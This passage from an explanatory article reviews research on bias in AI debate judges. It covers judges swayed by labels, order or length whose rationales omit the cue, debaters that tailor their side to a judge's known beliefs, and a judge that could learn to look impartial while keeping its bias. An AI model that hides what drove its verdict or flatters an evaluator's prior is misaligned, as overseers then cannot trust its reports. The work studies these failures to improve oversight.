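Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. On factual questions, each extra turn was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy no longer helps once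 the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

A judge's knowledge of the model's own answer could also affect debates. In many debate experiments, the experimenter assigns the sides, and the judge never learns which answer the model would have given on its own. But an overseer checking a real system will often know this answer or can guess it. Recchia and colleagues call the influence of this knowledge an implicit consultancy effect, because the judge has in effect heard from a consultant before the debate starts. They did not test multi-round debates, and caution that expert judges or stronger protocols might reduce the bias.

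### Neutral answers and one-sided verdicts

Asking an AI judge for its opinion before a debate may not reveal which side it will favour. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where it had data on people's answers, it generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people agreed.

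Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, served as answerers, judges and debaters. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they either compared an argument for each side, with a tie allowed, or scored each argument separately from 0 to 10. In the debates, two models argued and a third decided the outcome.

The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but took sides much more often when judging and debating. Part of this difference may come from the task. Judges were prompted to assess qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, so they could prefer one argument without having an opinion on the question. A judge that scored the two arguments separately also had to give both the same score to declare a tie.

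Radharapu and colleagues report that debate judges tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. If the quality of the arguments decided the outcome, changing the debaters should change more verdicts. The debated questions have no agreed answer, so the results can't show that the verdicts were wrong, but they suggest that a model that calls a question debatable may still favour one side when judging it.

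### Do debaters adapt to what the judge believes?

A debater that knows the judge's leaning can use it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral and other subjective questions. They kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. They described to each model a judge whose character clashed with the model's view, and let the model choose which side to defend. For instance, a model that had put duty before retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

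All four models switched sides much more often when they received such a description. But the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and had instructions to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models try to suit the judge, but it cannot show whether doing so wins debates.

In the debates that followed, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's prior may explain the result more simply. In debates with simultaneous speeches, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Most models would also probably agree on many of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, so a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. When GPT-5-chat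 compared pairs of arguments for clarity and relevance, it preferred those written against the debater's own view. This also suggests that the debaters did not win simply by writing better arguments.

In most debate protocols the experimenter assigns the sides, so a debater can adapt its arguments to the judge but can't change its answer. Rahman and colleagues' persona experiment resembles this case. Accuracy was about one point higher when the debaters knew the judge's persona, so the knowledge did no visible harm. However, both debaters knew the persona, which may have cancelled any advantage, and neither had been trained to win.

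Showing debaters a provisional verdict would probably lead them to adapt in the same way. Debaters can only infer the judge's opinion from a persona, whereas a provisional verdict gives it directly and can be updated after every round. The size of the effect is unknown. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' priors from the debaters in their 2026 experiments, while the debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* always saw the judge's probabilities, so neither study compares hiding the judge's views with showing them.

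If the debaters were assigned sides, the one who was behind could accept the judge's assumptions and argue from them. During training, the verdicts would improve only if honest debaters gained more from correcting the judge's misunderstandings than dishonest debaters gained from seeing which false claims the judge had believed.

The danger is greater when a model can choose its own answer, as an ordinary assistant does, because it can adopt the answer the judge already favours. The judge may then count its own opinion twice, first as a prior and again as the model's advice.

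## Can an AI judge look impartial without being so?

English law distinguishes actual bias, where something improper affects a judge's decision, from apparent bias, where the circumstances would make a sensible observer suspect this. An AI judge can have either without the other. Few people who rely on its verdicts will run a swap test. They will read the rationale it gives for a verdict, which can be very reasonable even when the judge is biased.

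### Actual and apparent bias in court

In 1923, two motorcycles collided, and the police prosecuted one of the riders, McCarthy, for dangerous driving. When the magistrates withdrew to consider their verdict, their deputy clerk went with them in case they wanted legal advice. He was a partner in the law firm claiming damages from McCarthy on behalf of the other rider. The magistrates convicted McCarthy. They later swore that the clerk had said nothing about the case, and the Lord Chief Justice believed them. In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), the King's Bench Division still quashed the conviction, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done."

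The modern test comes from the House of Lords in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually called Porter v Magill. An auditor investigating misconduct at Westminster City Council had announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, beside a stack of ring binders with a security guard apparently protecting them. The court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts would see a real possibility that he was biased, and decided that the observer would not. Lord Hope gave no weight to the auditor's own assurances that he was impartial. He relied instead on what the auditor had said and done. At the press conference, the auditor had stressed that his findings were provisional, and in his final decision he made no finding of wilful misconduct against three people he had provisionally found responsible for it.

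The UK Supreme Court applies the same test to arbitrators. According to the New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), the imagined observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. A court may consider a judge's statement about what he knew but doesn't have to accept it, and nobody may cross-examine the judge about it.

Courts prohibit both actual and apparent bias, partly because actual bias is hard to prove. Nobody could have rerun the magistrates' decision in McCarthy's case without the clerk in the room to see whether the clerk had affected it. A rule against apparent bias therefore catches some actual bias that would otherwise go undetected. The other reason, given in *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*, is that the parties and the public need confidence in the process.

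An experimenter can run the same case past an AI judge again without the suspicious circumstance, which no court could do. This makes actual bias much easier to detect, so the appearance of bias matters less as a substitute for it. Appearance still matters because it affects confidence in the judge, and because an overseer who checks a judge by reading a sample of its rationales is relying on appearance.

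### Four combinations

An AI judge is impartial if its verdicts ignore cues, such as a note in the prompt that describes one debater as an expert. Whether it looks impartial depends on what an observer concludes from its rationale, its tone and the procedure. An experimenter could test the judge's impartiality by running each debate twice, with the note attached to Alice and then to Bob.

| | Looks impartial | Looks partial |
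|---|---|---|
| Verdict ignores the note | The judge picks the same debater both times and answers each side's main arguments. | The judge picks the same debater both times, but sneers at the loser and remarks on who is the expert. |
| Verdict follows the note | The judge picks whichever debater has the note and explains that this debater argued more clearly. | The judge picks whichever debater has the note and explains that experts deserve more trust. |

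McCarthy's magistrates belong in the top right if their sworn statements were true. The procedure alone can put an AI judge there too. If the judge is a copy of the model whose answer one side is defending, an observer has reason to be suspicious, however fair the judge's rationale is.

The bottom-left combination is the most dangerous, because a reader will find nothing to object to in the rationale. Debate may make this combination easier to produce, because both debaters have already written the best case they can for their answers. A judge that picks a winner because of the note can fill its rationale with the winner's arguments.

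### How often do judges mention the cue that moved them?

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each text a made-up label, either the year it was written (2025 or 1950) or its source (a person, an expert, a language model or unknown). The researchers swapped the labels within each pair without changing the texts, and checked whether the judge's rationale mentioned the labels.

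GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 times when that answer was labelled as new and the other as old, and 42 times when the labels were reversed, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have changed. On the stories, its choices shifted by 16 points. Gemini's shifted by 16 points on the factual answers and 4 on the stories. None of the rationales mentioned a label, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

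Some of these shifts could be reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, although the judge could check by reading it. But if the judge gave weight to the date for this reason, it should have given that reason in its rationale. A date also has little bearing on whether a story is good. The smaller effects are also uncertain. GPT-4o's preference for human over machine authorship on factual questions was only 4 points, which could come from four changed verdicts.

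The omission is less surprising given the prompt, which asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better." That wording invites the judge to describe the text rather than explain how it reached its verdict, so we shouldn't conclude that the models were concealing anything. But an overseer who has only the rationale still can't see what was left out.

A larger experiment found more variety. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges, all now old models, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Here are some of the results:

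| Judge | Label | Texts | Size of net shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
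| GPT-4o | Male or female author | Stories | 2 | 0% |

The judges varied both in whether they mentioned a cue and in whether it affected their verdicts, and all four combinations appear here. Claude-3-Haiku had a very strong preference for new stories but never mentioned it. Qwen often mentioned the dates and let them influence its verdicts. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in a quarter of its rationales, with no net effect on its verdicts. GPT-4o neither mentioned gender nor noticeably responded to it.

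On average, rationales mentioned the label about 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% or less for stories. Gemma and Qwen account for more than nine-tenths of the mentions for factual answers, and the other four judges mentioned the label in about 1% of cases. How often a judge mentions the label on one kind of question is also a poor guide to how often it does so on another. Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of rationales about factual answers, compared with 13% for stories.

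The shift in the table is a net figure, so Gemma may have responded to ethnicity without favouring either group overall. The mention rate covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so Qwen's 57% might include every verdict that the date changed or very few of them. A mention also isn't necessarily an admission that the label affected the verdict, since a judge could bring up a label to dismiss it.

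Ye and colleagues saw a similar contrast between cues. Their judges praised answers for containing citations, even invented ones, but their rationales didn't reveal the effect of learning that an answer had been revised. These results agree with earlier research, cited by Marioriyad and colleagues, in which models followed hints planted in the prompt without mentioning them in their written reasoning. So although a rationale that mentions a cue is a useful warning, the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

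### When the label changes but the texts do not

A label can also change the rationale while leaving the verdict alone. To measure both effects, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, define a judge as cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

Here *X* is the texts, *C* is the cue, *r* is the verdict and *φ(e)* is some measurable feature of the explanation. Changing the cue should change neither the verdicts nor, on average, the explanations. The researchers call a violation of the first condition outcome anchoring and a violation of the second rationale anchoring. This use of "anchoring" is broader than in the literature on earlier judgements, because most of their cues are labels for who wrote a text.

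Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so there was usually little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
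- True: one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences.
- Flipped: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-after: flipped labels first, then the true ones once the judge has given a verdict.

"True" is a loose description in the experiments where a language model wrote both summaries, because one of the labels was false whichever summary it was attached to.

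The researchers also compared three ways of asking for a verdict. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. In the second, they told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge had to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, and could not change the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, and the total scores determined the verdict.

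This table shows how often the baseline judges chose summary 1:

| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but most of the shift seems to have come from the presence of labels, which somehow made the judges favour summary 1. Judges that trusted one label more than the other would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. Half the difference between the true and flipped columns estimates the effect of which summary carried which label, and it is 10 points for Gemma, 5 for Llama and zero for the rest.

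That reading assumes the labels were actually swapped. Tapwal and colleagues describe the flipped-label results as showing negligible anchoring in the main text but strong anchoring in the appendix, where they also describe the labels as fixed. If the labels weren't swapped, the two columns are similar simply because the labels were the same in both.

With Proof-Before-Preference, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons and almost as many when labels were present. Seeing the true labels raised no judge's share of verdicts for summary 1 by more than one percentage point. The ties agree with the human annotators, but a judge that always declared a tie would show the same large apparent improvement, so the protocol also needs testing on pairs where one summary is better. The baseline judges never declared a tie in these comparisons. Their prompt allowed ties, but the researchers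 also describe these judges as forced to choose. If they were, the comparison between protocols isn't fair.

### Robust or stubborn?

In the reveal-after condition, the judges learned that the labels had been the wrong way round and could change their verdicts. The table shows how often they did:

| Judge | Baseline | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
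| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Mistral and Zephyr may have changed their verdicts because they were corrected, although Tapwal and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the judges followed the labels. Mistral chose summary 1 every time, both with flipped labels and when it saw the true labels from the start. The true labels therefore gave it no reason to change, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when they were revealed. Zephyr did the same with 82%. The models in Kim and Khashabi's experiments similarly gave up answers when a user objected.

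The low revision rates for Proof-Before-Preference are harder to interpret because of the ties. With flipped labels, Llama declared 917 ties and picked a summary only 83 times. It then revised 5% of its verdicts, or about 50. If all 50 were among the 83, it changed about 60% of its preferences. The published figures don't show whether they were, but a low overall rate is compatible with quite unstable preferences.

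Even a truly low rate can't distinguish a robust judge from a stubborn one, because this experiment never gave the judges a good reason to change. A label is no evidence about which summary is better, so the best possible judge would revise nothing, and so would a judge that refused to reconsider anything. An experimenter would need to add a correction that matters, such as telling the judge that the quotation behind its verdict was invented:

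| | Verdicts revised after a label is corrected | Verdicts revised after a decisive quotation proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Robust judge | 5% | 70% |
| Stubborn judge | 5% | 10% |
| Judge that gives in to any correction | 80% | 85% |

The House of Lords had this kind of evidence about the auditor. He dropped three of his provisional findings after hearings that gave him a reason to reconsider. If he had dropped them because somebody complained about the press conference, that would have been much weaker evidence of his impartiality.

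A debate judge that locks its notes after the last speech can take every rebuttal into account. If it locked them after round one, it couldn't remove a point that the opponent refuted in round two, so the protocol itself would anchor the judge to that point.

### What the anchoring measures can and cannot show

Tapwal and colleagues summarise outcome anchoring with a ratio. Compared with the blind condition, let *L* be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, *O* the increase for the other summary and *T* the increase in ties, counting any decrease as zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio is

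$$\text{outcome anchoring}=\frac{L}{L+O+T}$$

If a judge never declares ties, every verdict one summary gains is one the other loses. Only one of *L* and *O* can then be above zero, so the ratio is 1 if verdicts move towards the label at all and 0 otherwise. Llama's baseline ratio of 1.00 with true labels represents 390 extra verdicts out of 1,000, but one extra verdict would have produced the same ratio.

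The problem remains when ties are allowed. With Proof-Before-Preference, Qwen's verdicts for the favoured summary rose from 58 to 68 and its verdicts for the other rose from 57 to 60, so the ratio is 0.010 / 0.013, or 0.77. With the criteria-first prompt, Gemma's verdicts rose from 97 to 680 and from 63 to 105, which gives 0.93. The two ratios look similar, but the first comes from a shift of one percentage point and the second from a shift of 58. *L* alone, which the researchers also report, is far more informative.

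The reported results have no confidence intervals. This hardly matters for shifts as large as the baseline judges' 29 to 49 points with true labels, because the margin of error on 1,000 independent verdicts is only about three points. The ratios for Proof-Before-Preference, however, depend on a few verdicts and could easily have been different.

The measures of rationale anchoring have more serious problems. They use only comparisons where the judge reached the same verdict with flipped labels as without labels. To find out how much the explanation changed, the researchers convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate

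$$\text{drift}=\frac{1-\cos(e_{\text{flipped}},e_{\text{blind}})}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical explanations and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions, so drift runs from 0 to 1. The reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81, but a drift of 0.78 implies a cosine of −0.56, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The reported averages may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the researchers also define.

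The other measure is the share of explanations whose embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. An explanation unaffected by the labels might be closer to either description, so 0.5 is a natural neutral value. Mistral has the highest reported share, about 0.43, and three judges are at 0.10 or below. The researchers describe Mistral's explanations as strongly aligned with the label, but most of them were closer to the description of the other label. To show any effect of the label, the researchers would have to compare this share with the share for explanations written without labels.

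Their tests of style are easier to interpret. They padded one summary with redundant text and counted how often the explanation echoed the cue, for instance by praising the padding as "detail":

| Protocol | Shift towards the padded summary (points) | Explanations that echo the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 11 | 30% to 55% |
| Criteria first | 9 to 14 | 48% to 70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 | 15% to 26% |

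Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. The criteria-first judges were the most affected on both measures, even though a verdict organised around accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency looks more careful than a bare preference. The criteria may have given these judges more ways to reward the cue, since padding can be mistaken for completeness and confidence for fluency.

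The two research groups also disagree about what makes a good rationale. Marioriyad and colleagues want a judge to mention any label that influences it. Under Tapwal and colleagues' definition, a rationale that changes in response to a label counts against the judge, even if the change accurately discloses the label's influence. These standards don't conflict when the judge ignores the label, because there is no influence to disclose. But if the label affected the verdict, an unchanged rationale hides that influence.

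### Measuring appearance alongside substance

Both groups analysed the judges' rationales, but neither asked people whether the judges seemed impartial. Their analyses therefore show what an observer could notice in the rationales, but not whether that observer would conclude that the judge was impartial. A fuller test would separately measure how impartial the judges seem and compare that with how their verdicts respond to cues.

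An experimenter can fairly easily measure how evenly a judge's rationale covers the two sides by listing each debater's main arguments and counting how many it addresses. Addressing four of the winner's five arguments but only one of the loser's five doesn't prove unfairness, since one exposed flaw can rightly settle a debate. The gap is more suspicious if it depends on which debater loses, for example if the judge carefully answers Bob's arguments when it rejects them but ignores Alice's when it rejects hers.

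Experimenters should measure disclosure only on verdicts that a cue has changed. Suppose swapping a label reverses the verdict in 30 of 100 debates, and the judge names the label as a reason in six of those 30. Its disclosure rate is 20%, however often it mentions the label in the other 70. Experimenters should also use repeated readings to exclude random reversals, as in a swap test.

Following the legal test, researchers could show people transcripts and rationales, without the labels or any test results, and ask whether they think there is a real possibility of bias. Half the verdicts would be known to follow a label and half known to ignore it. If observers suspected bias in 40% of each group, a verdict's appearance would not help them identify bias. If they suspected it in 60% of the label-driven verdicts and 20% of the others, appearance would have some value as a warning, but observers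 would still miss two in five biased verdicts. Liu and colleagues' detective debates are not encouraging, since people reported biased argument almost as often in unmanipulated debates as in manipulated ones. However, they were assessing debaters rather than a judge.

Observers could also test for rationale anchoring, without embeddings, by guessing from the judge's rationale which debater had carried the label. The experimenter would use only debates where the verdict was the same under both labellings, because otherwise observers could guess from who won. If they were right 50% of the time, the rationale would contain no detectable trace of the label. If they were right 65% of the time, the label would have affected how the judge wrote about the debaters, even if the judge never mentioned it.

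The observer in *Magill v. Porter* is informed as well as fair-minded, so a second group should know more, such as the full prompt, which model was judging and the results of its swap tests. If these observers still distrusted a judge that passed every test, perhaps because it was a copy of one of the debaters, the problem would lie in the procedure, as it did with McCarthy's magistrates. If they trusted a judge until they saw its test results, its rationales would have misled them.

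Training a judge only to look impartial is a poor approach because it can leave the judge's bias in place. The judge from the first section, which favours longer speeches, could learn to discuss both sides evenly and praise the winner's reasoning without changing any of its verdicts. It would then score higher for balance, and observers would be less likely to suspect it of bias.

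## What keeps an AI judge impartial, and at what cost?

The surest way to stop a cue from affecting a judge is to hide it. An experimenter can hide a source label or an old score, but not a transcript's order or a speech's length. For those cues, the experimenter has to present the debate differently, use a judge that responds to them less, or correct the verdicts afterwards. Most experiments on these remedies were done on grading tasks. Several remedies reduce one bias but leave another in place or make it worse.

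### Changing what the judge sees

Deleting an earlier score or a source label works no matter how the judge would have reacted to it, whereas a warning to ignore earlier scores helped in only one of the two settings Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. But deletion covers only what the experimenter adds to the prompt. If Alice writes in her speech that a panel of experts has already sided with her, someone has to remove the claim or let Bob answer it.

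Experimenters can also remove formatting, and Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging. When two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, they preferred the version with headings, bullet points and bold type 57% of the time. Four of the five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Plain text is an easy remedy for most speeches, though the layout of a table or a piece of code can help a judge follow the argument.

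An experimenter can keep a judge from seeing its own provisional verdict by asking for a verdict only after the last speech, or by having a fresh judge decide after each round in a new conversation that contains the transcript so far but no earlier verdict. Fresh judges still produce a turn-by-turn record, but with speeches as long as Khan and colleagues', they would read 300, 600 and 900 words over three rounds, twice as much in total as one judge reading at the end. If the debaters see the provisional verdicts, those verdicts can still influence the final judge through the speeches the debaters write in response.

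Waiting until the end avoids this, but then an honest debater can't find out that the judge has misunderstood something. Waiting also doesn't guarantee that early and late speeches get the weight they deserve, since people who judge only at the end have often favoured what they heard first.

### Judging both orders

Suppose the arguments in a debate justify a 60% probability that Alice is right. The table shows the probability that three judges give her in each order:

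| Judge | Alice first | Bob first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Favours whoever speaks first | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Favours the longer speech, which is Alice's | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Averaging the two orders removes the order effect because speaking first helps Alice as much as it helps Bob. It doesn't remove the effect of length, because Alice's speech is longer in both orders. If the order effect were lopsided, averaging would remove only part of it. For example, if speaking first raised Alice's probability from 60% to 75% and speaking second lowered it only to 55%, the average would be 65%.

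Averaging percentages is less accurate when a judge is nearly certain. Suppose the odds on Alice should be 9 to 1, or 90%, and speaking first triples a debater's odds. The judge gives Alice 27 to 1 (96.4%) when she speaks first and 3 to 1 (75%) when she speaks second, and these percentages average 85.7%. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which is the same as averaging the log-odds, gives the correct 9 to 1.

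If the judge returns only a winner, a common rule is to declare a tie whenever swapping the order changes the verdict. In the earlier swap test of 200 debates, 150 verdicts stayed the same and 50 changed. Suppose 120 of the 150 unchanged verdicts were right. In each of the other 50 debates, exactly one of the two verdicts was right, so a single reading in a random order would be right in about 145 of the 200 debates, or 72.5%. The tie rule gives 120 right verdicts, 30 wrong ones and 50 ties. This raises accuracy to 80% among the decided debates but leaves a quarter of all debates undecided.

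### Swapping, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias on five judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The judges compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing. Three of the strategies were:

- Swap: judge both orders and declare a tie if they disagree.
- Reasoning: analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict.
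- Combined: use reasoning and a rubric with five criteria, in both orders, with the same tie rule.

The table shows how much each strategy changed agreement with human labels, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt:

| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
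| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

A rubric alone made little difference on MT-Bench, and it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points. The combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash on MT-Bench are the best supported, because they remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With the combined strategy, Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation, slightly ahead of Claude's 69.5% at about $0.015. A cheaper judge with a better procedure can therefore match a more expensive one, at least on ordinary chat questions.

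The two benchmarks treat ties differently, which explains much of the contrast between them. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares more ties can agree with them more often. With the combined strategy, Flash's share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, which may account for some of its gain, but Claude's share fell from 24% to 12%, so its gain can't have come from declaring more ties. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. A debate about a question with one right answer is more like LLMBar, so an experimenter should average the log-odds rather than declare ties.

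The combined strategy also did not remove length bias. On 50 pairs in which the longer answer mostly added filler, Soumik measured the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. With the combined strategy, the difference rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for Llama and from −0.04 to 0.28 for GPT-4o. It fell only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.40 to 0.32. The samples are small, but the results agree with the worked example, in which judging both orders does not remove length bias.

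### Judges that reason before deciding

Some models have a built-in reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched this mode on and off in three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judges compared answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. They also tried giving the judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the results for the largest of the three:

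| | Plain prompt | Reference answer | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy on hard chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 84.2% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy on reasoning tasks | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |
| Computation, relative to the plain prompt | 1 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points. Showing the judge seven solved examples raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt. Safety was an exception, since a detailed rubric reached 95.3% there without reasoning. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so reasoning can't make up for a judge that is too weak for the task.

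Verdicts were also more consistent with reasoning. When the researchers swapped the answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept 91.3% of its verdicts with reasoning and 83.4% without. When they told it that 90% of people preferred one answer, it kept 91.8% with reasoning and 86.6% without.

But reasoning also raised the judge's consistency from 89.2% to 93.8% when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Against that rough baseline, the majority claim lowered consistency by a further 2.6 points without reasoning and 2.0 with it, so most of the improvement there seems to be general steadiness. For position, reasoning shrank the extra drop from 5.8 points to 2.5, which is better evidence of reduced bias. For padding, which the researchers tested only on hard chat and reasoning tasks, the extra drop barely changed, from 10.4 points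 to 9.4.

A debate judge should probably use reasoning on hard questions, where it raised accuracy most. But step-by-step analysis did not reliably stop GPT-4.1 from anchoring on earlier scores and labels.

### Training a judge to ignore cues

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the cue is misleading. They started with pairs of answers where one was known to be better. For biases toward cues such as length, invented citations and confident wording, GPT-4o wrote new, worse answers that contained subtle errors and displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked whether the known better answer was still better than the new one, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

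They trained two kinds of judge. The first writes out its reasoning and verdict. It learned from 100 of GPT-4o's worked examples for each bias, then from reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for picking the better answer. The second is a reward model, and its training pushed the better answer's score above the scores of all the worse ones. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in these results:

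| Judge | Training | Correct verdicts that a cue reversed | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Written verdict | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Written verdict | Ordinary pairs and misleading cues | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Score only | Ordinary pairs | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
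| Score only | Ordinary pairs and misleading cues | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |

Compared with the same training on ordinary pairs, training with misleading cues roughly halved the reversals in the first judge and cut them by more than half in the second. It also lowered their accuracy on JudgeBench by 3.7 and 4.0 points, respectively. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and the score-only judge gained 3.2 points on RewardBench. Using as many misleading pairs as ordinary ones made the first judge no more robust and lowered its accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

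Both trained judges were more accurate with the cue than without it, although a judge that ignored the cue should be about equally accurate either way. In training, length, citations and the other stylistic cues always appeared in a wrong answer, so the judges may have learned to treat them as signs of a wrong answer. The edited pairs may also have been easier to judge, because the researchers kept only those on which Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the human label. Testing the judges with the cue attached to the better answer would distinguish these explanations. The difference matters in debate, where a judge that treats citations this way would penalise an honest debater for quoting a real source.

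The twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues covered don't include the effect of seeing an earlier score. Their method could cover it by attaching random earlier verdicts to training debates. Half of these verdicts would have to be right, or the judge might learn to contradict the earlier verdict.

### Limiting the effect of bias on the scores

Another approach leaves the judge alone and changes its scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a procedure that limits how far a measured bias can move them. It has four steps:

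1. The judge scores a fixed set of *d* items, which gives a list of scores *f(D)*.
2. The experimenter changes a cue in one item, for example its formatting, and the judge scores the new set, *D′*. After many such changes, the experimenter calculates the sensitivity Δ, the root mean square of the distance between the old and new scores.
3. The experimenter shrinks every score towards a central value μ, replacing a score *x* with α*x* + (1 − α)μ, where α is between 0 and 1. This also multiplies the sensitivity by α.
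4. The experimenter adds a little random noise to each score.

Writing *M* for the whole procedure, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big]\le\delta$$

In words, a random change of the measured kind moves the final scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. The noise has a normal distribution, and its standard deviation may be at most

$$\sigma_{\max}=\frac{\tau-\alpha\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}}{\sqrt{2\left(d+2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)}+2\ln(2/\delta)\right)}}$$

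With 500 items, a sensitivity (Δ) of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, αΔ√(2/δ) is 1.41 if the scores aren't shrunk (α = 1). This exceeds the tolerance, so the procedure can't give the guarantee. With α = 0.25, the value falls to 0.35, and the noise can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.004. If the central value is 3, scores of 4 and 2 then become roughly 3.25 and 2.75.

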